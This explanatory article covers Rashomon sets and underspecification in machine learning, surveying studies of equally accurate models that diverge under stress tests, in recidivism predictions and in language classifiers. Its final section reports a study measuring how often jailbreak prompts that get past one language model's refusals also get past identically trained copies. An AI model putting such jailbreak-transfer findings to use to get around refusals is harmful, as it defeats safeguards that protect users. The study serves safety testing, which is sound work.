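# Rashomon sets and choosing among equally accurate models for safety

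## What does it mean for many models to fit the data equally well?

In machine learning, a Rashomon set is the collection of models that perform almost as well as the best available model on a given dataset. The set is often large. Its members can have the same accuracy and still rely on different information, make different predictions about the same person, or behave differently when conditions change. In practice, which one gets deployed is often a matter of chance, because a developer trains one model, sees a good score and deploys it without seeing the others that fit the data about as well. Researchers study Rashomon sets to learn how much these unseen models differ, and whether developers can pick a fairer, simpler or more robust one with little loss of accuracy. In AI safety, researchers hope to pick an aligned model, one that behaves as its developers and users intend, including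 in situations unlike its training.

### Models, loss and held-out data

A model here is a function that takes an input, such as the details of a loan application, and returns an output, such as a prediction that the applicant will repay. Its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, determine which output it returns for each input. A model class is the range of functions under consideration, such as all linear formulas in the applicant's income and age, or all neural networks of a certain shape. Training means searching that class for weights that make the outputs match the training data, a collection of examples with known answers. The loss is the number that training is meant to lower, such as the share of examples the model gets wrong or the average squared distance between its predictions and the true values.

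A low loss on the training data proves little by itself, because a flexible enough model can memorise the examples. Developers therefore set some data aside before training and measure the finished model on it. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes good performance on this held-out data as a contract about the model's aggregate performance on future data from the same source. The contract doesn't cover how the model handles individual cases, or how it performs if the source changes.

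The statistician Leo Breiman named the Rashomon effect after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses to the same crime tell incompatible stories about it. In an essay on the two cultures of statistical modelling, Breiman (2001) observed that different equations can fit the same data about equally well while giving different accounts of it. His simplest case was a regression in which an analyst wants the best formula using five of 30 candidate variables. There are about 140,000 possible subsets, and many of the resulting formulas generally have an error within 1% of the lowest. Breiman wrote out three such formulas as an illustration, and only one variable appears in more than one of them. An analyst who used the best formula to decide which variables matter would probably have reached a different conclusion from a slightly different sample.

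He had seen the effect with other methods too. Removing a random 2 or 3% of the training data could produce a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. When he trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, with new random starting weights each time, he found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

### The Rashomon set and its tolerance

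Later researchers turned Breiman's observation into a definition. Let F be the model class, L(f) the loss of a model f, and L* the lowest loss that any model in F achieves. For a tolerance ε, the Rashomon set is

R(ε) = {f ∈ F : L(f) ≤ L* + ε}.

If the best model errs on 10% of cases and the tolerance ε is 0.01, the Rashomon set contains every model in the class that errs on at most 11%. People choose the tolerance, but some tolerance is hard to avoid. A test set of 10,000 cases measures an accuracy of 90% with a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, so a ranking based on smaller differences would mostly reflect luck.

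The loss in the definition usually means the loss on the data at hand. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, distinguish this computable set from a "true" Rashomon set, which uses the expected loss over everything the data source could produce and can't be computed. They prove that membership in the two sets nearly coincides for a single model chosen before anyone looks at the data and a fixed threshold. With 10,000 examples and a loss between 0 and 1, the chance that such a model meets the threshold on the data while its true loss exceeds the threshold by more than 0.02 is below 0.04%. The guarantee is weaker for a model found by searching through many candidates on the same data, which is how people usually find models.

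Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, a review of 80 papers, object that most formal work defines equivalence by loss alone. They propose that the developer choose several measures, each with its own tolerance, and count two models as equivalent only if they are within tolerance on all of them. This is closer to how organisations choose models. Each added measure can shrink the set, but its members can still differ on anything nobody measures.

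### An example with two features

Suppose that in every training example, two features, x₁ and x₂, both equal the label y. In a hospital's data, x₁ might record whether a scan shows a sign of disease, and x₂ whether it shows a smudge that one particular scanner leaves on its images. If that scanner happened to image all the sick patients and nobody else, the two features would always be equal.

A linear model of the two features has the form f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Because the features have the same value, x, the prediction is (w₁ + w₂)x, and the average squared error is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)² times the average of x². The error is therefore zero whenever the weights sum to 1. The model with weights (1, 0), which uses only the disease, fits perfectly. So does (0, 1), which uses only the smudge, and so do the infinitely many other pairs on the line w₁ + w₂ = 1, such as (½, ½) and (3, −2).

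Held-out data from the same hospital cannot separate these models, because the features coincide there too. Every model would still have a perfect score after a million more patients of the same kind. A patient who has the disease and went through a different scanner, so that x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, can separate them. The prediction for this patient is w₁, so the four models just named return 1, 0, ½ and 3. If the correct label is 1, this one case is enough to show that w₁ must be 1 and w₂ must be 0.

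Training still returns one point on the line, and the starting weights determine which. The usual method, gradient descent, changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Here the loss depends only on the sum of the weights, so each step changes both by the same amount and the difference w₁ − w₂ stays constant. Training that starts from (0, 0) ends at (½, ½). Starting from (0.8, −0.4) leads to (1.1, −0.1), a model that relies mostly on the disease, while starting from (−0.4, 0.8) leads to (−0.1, 1.1), which relies mostly on the smudge. In neural networks, the starting weights are usually random.

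D'Amour and colleagues give a less artificial example from epidemiology. A standard model of an epidemic has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and only that difference can be estimated from the case counts. A transmission rate of 0.3 per day with ten infectious days gives a growth rate of 0.2, and so does 0.7 per day with two infectious days. Both pairs fit the first weeks equally well, but over the whole epidemic the first predicts a peak with about 30% of the population infected, and the second a peak under 5%. In their own simulation, D'Amour and colleagues obtained peaks that were orders of magnitude apart, and the value of D at which the fitting procedure started determined the forecast. Epidemiologists deal with this by using outside evidence, such as studies of how long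 patients carry the virus.

### Underspecification

D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified when it could return many models with equivalent held-out performance and includes no way to select among them. The concept overlaps with that of a Rashomon set, but underspecification is a property of the process that produces models, including its starting weights, step sizes and stopping point. A Rashomon set is a set of models determined by the model class, data, loss and tolerance, whether or not any known method could find them. A training process may be able to reach only a small part of that set. In the hospital example, gradient descent from small random weights will practically never return (101, −100), although that model fits the data as well as any other.

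Inductive bias is whatever makes a process favour some models over others that fit equally well. For example, gradient descent from zero splits the weight evenly between identical features. It does this consistently, whether or not a feature is medically relevant, so the smudge gets half the weight in the decision.

Choosing among top-scoring models can fix some failures but not others. Sometimes the best-scoring model depends on the wrong thing. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. If the marks carry information from the surgeon's examination that the rest of the image lacks, a model that ignores them will score worse on held-out data. Choosing another top scorer would not remove that fault, so somebody would have to change the data or accept a lower score. Under underspecification, a good model may be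 among the top scorers even though the training process returns a different one.

Comparing training runs that differ only in arbitrary details can help distinguish the two kinds of failure. The runs should share a fault if the data force it on every good model, but diverge if it comes from underspecification. Researchers look for divergence with stress tests, which evaluate models on inputs built to reveal how they generalise. D'Amour and colleagues found such divergence in image, language and medical systems.

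### How large the set is, and how much its members disagree

The Rashomon ratio is the size of the Rashomon set as a fraction of the model class. For a finite class, it is the number of models in the set divided by the number in the class. When the weights vary continuously, Semenova, Rudin and Parr divide the volume of the set by the volume of the class. The ratio is also the probability that a model picked uniformly at random from the class is in the set. If the ratio is 1%, 459 independent random picks have a 99% chance of including at least one model from the set.

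The ratio depends heavily on how broadly one defines the class of models, so a small ratio can accompany a very large set of good models. In the hospital example, suppose the tolerance admits any weights whose sum lies between 0.9 and 1.1. If each weight may range from 0 to 1, the good models fill 19% of the square of possible weights. If each weight may range from −10 to 10, they fill just under 1%, although the wider class contains every good model in the narrower one and many more.

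The number of models is also a poor guide to how much their behaviour varies, since different weights can produce identical outputs. If a formula contains both age in years and age in days, weight can move between the two without changing any prediction. Neural networks have this redundancy throughout. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the function unchanged, so a layer of k units has k! equivalent arrangements, or 3,628,800 for ten units. These arrangements all behave the same way, so they count as one model for a safety question. Semenova, Rudin and Parr therefore define a second ratio, the pattern Rashomon ratio, which counts distinct patterns of predictions on the dataset.

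Predictive multiplicity is disagreement on individual cases among models with equal overall accuracy. Its two standard measures, ambiguity and discrepancy, compare a baseline model, the one a developer would deploy by default, with every other member of the Rashomon set. Ambiguity is the share of cases whose prediction at least one other member would reverse. Discrepancy is the largest share of cases that any single other member would reverse. For example, a lender might have 100 applicants and ten alternatives to the baseline, each of which reverses its decision on two applicants, with no applicant affected by more than one model. The discrepancy is 2%, because no single model reverses more than two decisions. The ambiguity is 20%, because the outcome for twenty applicants depends on which model the lender picks.

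Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if the lender swapped its model for another. Accuracy limits discrepancy because two yes-or-no classifiers can disagree only where one of them is wrong. If the baseline errs on 5% of cases and a rival on 6%, they disagree on at most 11%. Ambiguity counts the people who could complain that an equally good model would have treated them differently. It has no such limit, since each rival may err on different people. Summaries of the field sometimes describe ambiguity as conflict between two models, which confuses it with discrepancy.

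A larger Rashomon set does not necessarily contain more disagreement. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 neural networks on tabular and image data, varying one source of randomness at a time: the starting weights, the order of the examples, or dropout, which switches off random units during training. Varying the starting weights often gave smaller Rashomon sets, because accuracy varied more and fewer networks came close to the best, but the networks in those sets disagreed more. The other two sources generally gave larger sets of models that agreed more. The study also found that networks with similar accuracy could rely on different input features.

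All these measures miss disagreements that don't appear in the data used to compute them. In the hospital example, the disease model and the smudge model agree on all of the hospital's own patients, so ambiguity and discrepancy are both zero and there is only one pattern of predictions. A developer who ran all these checks on held-out data from the hospital would conclude that the choice of model made no difference, and would be wrong about the first patient from another scanner.

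### Where the multiplicity comes from

*Why are there many equally good models?* (Parikh, 2026) sorts the causes of model multiplicity into statistical, structural and procedural ones. These categories are useful because they indicate what would eliminate the multiplicity.

Statistical multiplicity comes from having too few examples, or noisy ones. A sample only approximates its source, so models whose true losses differ slightly can look the same on it. For a class of a given flexibility, the standard bound on the gap between measured and true loss shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so four times the data halves it. Parikh holds that this kind of multiplicity vanishes in the limit of infinite data. Sampling error does vanish, but models whose true losses are within a fixed tolerance of the best stay in the set. Suppose the two hospital features were correlated at 0.99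 rather than identical. With both scaled to a variance of 1, a model that used the smudge in place of the disease would have a squared error of 0.02 however many patients the hospital recorded, so it would always remain in the set of a developer who tolerates 0.02.

Collecting more data of the same kind does not remove structural multiplicity. The original hospital example is structural, and so are many cases in medicine. If doctors tend to give a drug to their stronger patients and the records do not mention strength, a range of drug effects fits the records equally well, and more records do not narrow it. An experiment or an extra assumption would narrow the range, but the assumption could not be checked against the data. The loss in neural networks has many separate low points of similar depth, and Parikh counts this as structural too.

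Procedural multiplicity comes from how people train models. Random starting weights, the order of the examples, early stopping and a limited computing budget all affect which model a training run produces. Restricting the model class can have a similar effect if it excludes the best model and leaves many nearly equal substitutes. A developer can in principle change all of this, but removing the randomness would not make the result less arbitrary. Someone who always starts from the same random weights gets the same model every time, but the choice of those weights was still arbitrary.

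As Parikh notes, the causes mix in any real system, and he lists the work of D'Amour and colleagues under both structural and procedural causes. In the hospital example, the structural cause is that the data allow every solution on the line, and the procedural cause is that the starting weights determine which one training reaches. Adding one patient from another scanner would help there, but better optimisation would not.

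### How noise enlarges the set

Noise has the most developed theory of the reasons why many models can fit the data equally well. In this literature, noise means randomness in the labels. For example, whether a released prisoner will reoffend within two years depends partly on events that no record contains.

Random label noise shrinks the measured gap between classifiers, which can bring worse ones into the Rashomon set. Suppose one classifier errs on 5% of cases and another on 8%, and that 20% of the labels then flip at random. A classifier with true error e now has a measured error of e + 0.2(1 − 2e), so their measured errors rise to 23% and 24.8%, and the gap shrinks from 3 points to 1.8. With a tolerance of 2 points, the worse classifier is now in the Rashomon set.

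*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes another, less direct way that noise raises the Rashomon ratio, the fraction of models in a class that perform well. Noise makes the loss vary more from one sample to the next, which widens the gap between performance on training data and on new data. Analysts notice this gap when they validate their models and respond by moving to a simpler class, such as shallower decision trees. The simpler class has a higher Rashomon ratio because the number of bad models grows faster than the number of good ones as a class becomes more complex.

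Semenova and colleagues prove some of these steps under stated conditions and support others by experiment. Across 19 datasets, the Rashomon ratio, or its counterpart for patterns of predictions, fell as they allowed deeper trees or linear models with more variables. On 12 datasets, they randomly flipped up to a quarter of the labels, 25 times at each noise level, while keeping the model class fixed at small decision trees. The number of trees in the Rashomon set rose on average, so noise enlarges the set even when no analyst reacts to it. Disagreement between the distinct prediction patterns rose on most of the datasets and stayed flat on two that were probably noisy to begin with. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence linking noise to disagreement is mostly experimental. They prove an upper bound on disagreement that rises with noise, but no lower bound.

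*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) describes a large Rashomon effect in most real tabular datasets (rows and columns of records), but warns that tiny Rashomon sets are easy to construct. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, puts computer vision and language among the "non-noisy" problems, where a picture of a chair always shows a chair and the effect may be weaker. This holds for recognising chairs, but it fits a language model's basic task less well, since most sentences have many legitimate continuations and no model can predict the next word with certainty. Multiplicity can also arise without noise, as it does in the hospital example, where two features always occur together in the data. That can happen in the text and images used by modern AI as easily as in a table.

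### Seeds, checkpoints and the training of language models

Developers train a large language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, which is long and expensive, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Post-training then shapes its behaviour, for instance through examples of good answers and rewards for responses that people or other models rate highly. Developers periodically save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, and can start many separate rounds of post-training from the same pretrained checkpoint.

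Arbitrary choices enter at both stages. Many of them depend on the random seed, the number that determines the random number generator's output and therefore things like the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Two runs with the same code and data but different seeds will generally end with different weights. When to stop training is another arbitrary choice, since several checkpoints from a single run may all score within the tolerance.

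A developer who wants several models to choose from can repeat post-training with new seeds, which costs far less than repeating pretraining. But these models all start from the same pretrained weights, so they may cover only a small part of the Rashomon set. The tolerance is also harder to apply than it was with the hospital's patients, because no single loss determines whether two versions of a general-purpose assistant perform equally well.

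## How differently do equally accurate classifiers behave?

Classifiers sort inputs into categories. Their accuracy on held-out data is a single number, so researchers can hold it fixed and compare how the classifiers otherwise behave. D'Amour and colleagues, a team of 40 mostly at Google, released the founding study of this kind in 2020 and published it in 2022. Its models are old and small by current standards. The largest language model has 340 million parameters, and none of the models is a general-purpose assistant. Studies comparing generative language models trained with different random seeds came later.

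### Retraining with only the seed changed

In this protocol, researchers train the same model many times, changing only an arbitrary choice, usually the random seed. They confirm that held-out accuracy barely changes between runs, then give all the models the same stress tests. Some tests compare accuracy across subgroups, such as patients with different skin types. Others use data from a changed source, such as a new camera, or alter one detail of an input and check whether the output changes when it shouldn't. Because the runs share their architecture, data and code, only the arbitrary choice can explain a difference between them.

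D'Amour and colleagues looked for three properties before they attributed a difference between runs to underspecification. The spread between runs should be large, for instance compared with the spread in held-out accuracy. It should also be hard to predict from held-out accuracy. If it is easy to predict, the tolerance for counting models as equally accurate was too loose, and the higher-scoring models were better overall. Finally, the spread should reflect consistent differences in how the models treat inputs rather than random errors.

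The protocol can detect underspecification but can't rule it out, because models in the Rashomon set that training never returns may differ on a property even when all the runs agree on it. In the hospital example, all runs that start from zero weights end at the same model, so comparing them would not detect any underspecification.

### Photographs, medical scans and hospital records

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on held-out photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

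They repeated the test with 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier pretrained on a much bigger image collection. All 30 started from the same pretrained checkpoint and differed only in fine-tuning. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets. ObjectNet is a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

| Test images | 50 ResNet-50 models | 30 BiT models |
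|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The larger model did better on every test, but its copies still diverged, and on images with changed contrast they diverged more than the ResNet-50 copies did. Much of the disagreement also doesn't show up in average accuracy. The ResNet-50 copies had nearly identical accuracy on ObjectNet, yet two of them typically gave different answers for 51% of its images, compared with about 25% of ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same kinds of object.

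Ten copies of a classifier that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs differed more on images from a camera type not used in training than on the standard test set. The new camera set had only 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard set, but the extra spread was still unlikely to be due to chance in a test that accounted for this (one-sided p = 0.007). Two of the copies also gave similarly reliable probabilities on the four familiar cameras, but their reliability clearly differed on the new one.

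The evidence from skin images is weaker. Ten copies of a classifier for skin conditions seemed to vary more within some skin types than overall. When D'Amour and colleagues shuffled the skin-type labels to see how much spread chance would produce, only one of the four types they reported stood out (p = 0.03). With four comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one result that strong about 11% of the time. They call this analysis exploratory.

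They also trained 15 models to predict acute kidney injury from the records of US veterans' hospitals, using five seeds for each of three network designs. The stress tests shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that had no direct bearing on the diagnosis. These changes should have had little effect on a model that had learned only physiology, but performance fell and varied more between models. Two models that differed only in their seed changed their decisions mostly for different patients and times. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained without timestamps did just as well on held-out data, so timestamps weren't necessary for accuracy.

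### Shortcuts in language classifiers

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. Developers adapt it to a task by fine-tuning, which is further training on labelled examples. To separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning, D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT with five random seeds and fine-tuned each of the resulting models with 20 more seeds, producing 100 models per task.

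In one task, models trained with different random seeds rated how similar two sentences are. The stress test compared a sentence about a person in some profession with the same sentence about a man and about a woman. The correlation between the gap in the two ratings and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, although all the models were about equally good at the task itself. In a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, the corresponding correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, while accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%. Earlier researchers had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 across different types of system, so the seed mattered about as much as the choice of system.

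Models from the same pretraining run tended to behave similarly, especially on the pronoun task. A developer who fine-tunes one public checkpoint many times may therefore never get a model with the weaker gender associations that a different pretraining seed would have produced.

Fine-tuning alone can produce very different models. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of a single BERT checkpoint to judge whether one sentence implies another. On held-out examples from the training dataset, MNLI, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average. The researchers then tested the copies on HANS, a set of sentence pairs built to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. This fails when subject and object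 swap places, so "the banker thanked the athlete" doesn't imply "the athlete thanked the banker". On pairs of this type, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%.

The copies seem to have learned different strategies. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the better ones as using syntax and the others as treating a sentence roughly as an unordered collection of words. It also cites a finding by Juneja and colleagues that the two groups occupy separate basins, which are regions of low loss in the space of possible weights.

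### Shared failures and divergent ones

The spread between models on a stress test helps to separate underspecification from structural failures. A structural failure comes from the data and affects every top-scoring model, as with the skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgeons' ink. It should lower stress-test accuracy by a similar amount in every run. If some runs avoid the fault and score just as well on held-out data, the problem is underspecification, and a developer could get a better model without giving up accuracy.

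McCoy and colleagues' 100 models differed widely when subject and object were swapped, but all of them failed on passive sentences. They nearly always classified "the student was stopped by the doctor" as implying "the student stopped the doctor", and none scored above 4% on such pairs.

A uniform failure doesn't prove that the data are at fault, because all the copies started from the same checkpoint and learned by the same method. They may share an inductive bias that other equally accurate models lack. McCoy and colleagues suggest reducing the variation between runs with stronger inductive biases or training data with more varied sentence structures. Either might also help with a shared failure, but training with more seeds probably wouldn't.

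Most real failures mix the two patterns, and the part that all the models share can be much larger than the part that varies between them. Pixelation lowered the ResNet-50 models' scores by 56 points on average. If those scores followed a bell curve, the best of 50 models would be expected to score about 25%, recovering only five or six of the lost points. Choosing among seeds helped far more in the sentence task, where the best copy scored 66% and the average was 19%. But guessing would score 50% on that task, so even the best copy did not reliably distinguish subject from object.

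### How much of the spread is measurement noise?

Some of the variation in accuracy between retrained models is due to chance in which test examples were chosen. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a small image classifier 60,000 times with different seeds. Test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. Jordan then split the test set in half. The top quarter of runs on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so nearly all of their advantage was due to chance.

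To estimate how much real variation remained, Jordan first calculated what chance would produce. Suppose a share εᵢ of the runs gets test image i wrong, and an error on one image says nothing about errors on the others. With n test images, the variance in accuracy between runs would then be

(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ).

Any variance beyond this means some runs really are better than others. By this method, the standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.033 points, less than a quarter of the standard deviation measured on the test set.

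For 1,000 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, Jordan estimated that accuracy had a true standard deviation of 0.034 percentage points on ordinary photographs like those in the training data, and 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of object. The small variation on photographs undermines claims that one seed is better than another on familiar data, but the larger variation on sketches supports the case for underspecification.

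For the pixelated photographs, the same formula gives a standard deviation of at most 0.18 points if errors are independent, based on the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set and an average accuracy of 19.7%. The observed standard deviation was 2.4 points. On ObjectNet, D'Amour and colleagues found that the spread was larger than randomly distributed errors would explain (p = 0.002 for ResNet-50). The spread on ordinary ImageNet was consistent with chance.

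The wide swings on HANS are also real, but a large gap between two models there may come from a single learned behavior, so it is weak evidence of how broadly they differ. HANS sentences are generated from templates, so a model that handles one example differently will often handle hundreds of near-copies differently too. In *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) divided the variation among ten BERT models into a part due to independent errors and a part due to examples whose answers change together. On HANS, the total standard deviation was 1.51 points, and independent errors alone would have produced 0.10. On ordinary held-out data, the figures were 0.24 and 0.18.

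### Whether accuracy can guide the choice

Developers usually keep the model with the highest held-out score, but how models rank on that score is mostly unrelated to how they rank on stress tests. A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they have no tendency to agree. For the 100 BERT models, D'Amour and colleagues found that held-out performance had a correlation of 0.07 with performance on HANS, 0.21 with gender associations in the similarity task and 0.08 with those in the pronoun task. The strongest correlations, about 0.4, were for text with spelling errors.

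Jordan's results suggest that when copies of a model hardly differ in true accuracy, their ranking on a test set is mostly luck and carries little information about anything else. Accuracy is more useful for comparing different designs. BiT beat ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs and on every stress test, but a developer couldn't use its score to predict which of the 30 copies would perform best under changed contrast.

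The problem also affects much simpler models. Neighbouring genetic variants often occur together, so a model can use any one of them as a stand-in for the group. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models of eye pressure that differed only in these stand-ins. The models' performance was similar on British participants in a large health database but varied far more on participants classed as non-British, and the rank correlation between performance on the two groups was 0.135. A standard method for picking the variants did slightly better than random picks on the British data and no better on the non-British data.

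Choosing a model by its stress test result avoids this problem, but only for the property tested. Among the BERT models, accuracy on HANS correlated at only about −0.1 to 0.2 with accuracy on other language stress tests, so the best model on one was seldom the best on another. Zhou and colleagues used 80% of a stress test to choose among checkpoints and measured accuracy on the other 20%. Compared with choosing by ordinary held-out accuracy, this raised average accuracy from 61.6% to 64.3% on HANS and from 41.1% to 48.2% on a test of numerical reasoning. Results still varied between seeds.

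### People whose classification flips

Models with equal true accuracy can still classify individual inputs differently, even on familiar data. In Jordan's test set, 36% of the 60,000 networks labeled one photograph correctly. When the inputs describe people, the choice of seed or model can decide someone's outcome.

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, measured how much similarly accurate classifiers disagree when predicting whether defendants and released prisoners will be arrested again or miss a court date. They used optimisation to search all linear classifiers for those that conflict with the best one, rather than retraining models with new seeds. On COMPAS, a much-studied dataset of criminal records, the best linear classifier was wrong about a third of the time. Another classifier, with accuracy within one percentage point of the best, reversed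 the best classifier's prediction for 17% of people (the discrepancy). For 44% of people, at least one classifier within that tolerance did so (the ambiguity). Across eight datasets, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%.

These are worst cases, and developers would ordinarily find much less disagreement between models. When the researchers fitted 1,100 linear classifiers by a standard method with varying settings, they found a discrepancy of 7% and an ambiguity of 10% on the same data.

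Equally accurate classifiers can disagree more often about some ethnic groups than others. In predictions of violent reoffending, Marx and colleagues found conflicting predictions for 72.9% of African Americans and 37.2% of white people. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), which studies models that output a probability of rearrest, reports an ambiguity of 98% for Hispanic people, 49% for white people and 39% for African Americans. The group most affected therefore depends on the data, the outcome and the measure. Adding a fairness criterion doesn't necessarily settle which model to choose. When Marx and colleagues looked for the COMPAS classifiers with the most equal accuracy between ethnic groups, they found 102 within 1% of the best on that criterion.

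*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) reaches a more reassuring conclusion in a study of RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. Singh and Castillo built 78 simple scoring models with similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates between groups, using records of past releases, and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. Two models picked at random agreed on 91% of people, whereas agreement could in principle fall to about 55% in a pool of models that err on a third of cases. Nearly 70% of people got the same prediction from all 78 models. The models weighted the inputs quite differently, but they mostly made the same mistakes and disagreed mainly about people close to the threshold between the two predictions.

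The choice of measure explains part of the contrast with Marx and colleagues. If nearly 70% of people get the same prediction from every model, just over 30% get a conflicting prediction from at least one. That share is the ambiguity, and it is well within the range that Marx and colleagues found. The average pair of models looks much more consistent because most models depart from the majority for only a few people. Singh and Castillo also limited how much the models could differ by requiring that signs of rehabilitation never raise a person's risk score and by keeping only models with small gaps in error rates between groups. They suggest that these requirements may explain some of the agreement.

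For the disputed cases, Singh and Castillo propose giving each person the lowest risk score that any of the 78 models assigns. This rule classified 71% of people correctly, compared with about 65% for single models chosen without the fairness search, partly because most people in the test group did not reoffend. It missed 31% of reoffenders, up from 17%.

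## Do language models trained the same way differ in safety?

Post-training teaches a language model to refuse dangerous requests, but people can often get around the refusals with specially worded prompts called jailbreaks. Safety testers usually examine one finished model and attribute its weaknesses to its training data and methods. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) asked whether a second model trained the same way would have the same weaknesses.

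Chang and colleagues began with 75 public base models, which had gone through pretraining but not post-training. Each has one billion weights. The models cover 25 data recipes, or ways of choosing and filtering the pretraining text, with three pretraining seeds per recipe. The pretraining seed determines the starting weights and the order of the text. The researchers then put every base model through the same safety post-training twice, with a different seed each time, which gave them 150 models. The post-training seed determines only the order of the examples.

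The post-training had two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate good answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns to make the better of two answers more likely. Chang and colleagues left out the reinforcement learning that often follows, in which a model generates answers and learns from the rewards they receive.

### Which prompts get past a model's refusals

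Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and a separate language model judged whether each answer was a refusal. A model that refused a prompt 15 times had a non-refusal rate of 0.25 on that prompt. Chang and colleagues compared two models by correlating their non-refusal rates across all the prompts. The correlation is 1 if the two models' rates rise and fall together perfectly from prompt to prompt.

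Twenty answers measure a rate only roughly, so even two identical models would score below 1. The researchers corrected for this with each model's reliability ρ, an estimate of how well its rates would correlate with its own rates from another 20 answers. For models a and b with a raw correlation r, the corrected correlation is

r / √(ρₐρ_b).

For example, a raw correlation of 0.930 between two models with reliabilities of 0.945 becomes 0.984.

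The table gives the average corrected correlation for each kind of pair. It also gives the chance that a prompt that gets past one model at least 90% of the time also gets past the other at least 90% of the time.

| Pair of models | Correlation | Chance that a reliable jailbreak carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Same pretraining run, new post-training seed | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| Same recipe, new pretraining seed | 0.811 | 60.9% |
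| Different recipe | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Most of the drop comes with the new pretraining run, and changing the data as well adds little. The order was the same in all 25 recipes.

Any two of these models agree to some extent, because some requests are easy to refuse and some jailbreak techniques work on almost every model. For 1,212 of the prompts, Chang and colleagues estimated the general effect of each request and each technique and subtracted both, leaving each model's reaction to particular combinations of the two. These reactions correlated at 0.946 between models from the same pretraining run, but at only 0.421 between models from different runs of the same recipe. They were distinctive enough for the researchers to match all 75 pretraining runs across post-training seeds. With only 50 random prompts, the researchers still found the right run 98% of the time.

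Models from different runs of the same recipe mostly fail on the same prompts, but at somewhat different rates. On the tenth of prompts that most often made one model fail, a model from another run failed only about 7% less often. Only about 0.2% of comparisons involved a prompt that succeeded against one model at least 90% of the time and against the other at most 10%. The ranking of attack techniques varied more between runs. The most effective technique against one model was also the most effective against a model from another run in 27% of pairs, compared with 67% when only the post-training seed changed.

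The judge made many mistakes, mostly by counting refusals as compliance. It put the average non-refusal rate at 53%, while an audit with human labels suggests about 28%. Models from the same run write similar answers, so the judge could have repeated its mistakes across them and inflated their correlation. To check this, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four of the models by hand. On these labels, with only three answers per prompt and no correction for noise, models from the same run correlated at 0.635 and models from different runs at 0.479. The 95% interval for the difference is 0.036 to 0.294, so the effect is still present with human labels, but its size is uncertain.

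### How often the refusals fail

Two models' non-refusal rates can correlate perfectly even when one model fails more often on every prompt, as with rates of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6 for one model and 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8 for the other on the same three prompts. Chang and colleagues therefore analysed the average non-refusal rate separately. The data recipe accounted for 49% of its variance across models, the pretraining run within a recipe for 32%, and the post-training seed for 19%. Choosing different data therefore changes how often a model fails much more than it changes which prompts it fails on.

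These shares are uncertain. The 95% interval for the recipe's share runs from 12% to 70%, and using a second judge changed the split to 23% for the recipe, 49% for the pretraining run and 28% for the post-training seed. On harmless prompts, where refusing is the mistake, the pretraining run accounted for 72% of the variance and the recipe for 12%.

### Were the models equally capable?

The recipes' base models differed in their scores on ten standard benchmarks, and recipes with higher scores tended to have lower non-refusal rates, with a correlation of −0.41. Chang and colleagues didn't compute an interval for this correlation, and one unusual recipe may have influenced it. Still, some of the difference between recipes could reflect general ability, so the 49% share doesn't measure how much equally good models differ.

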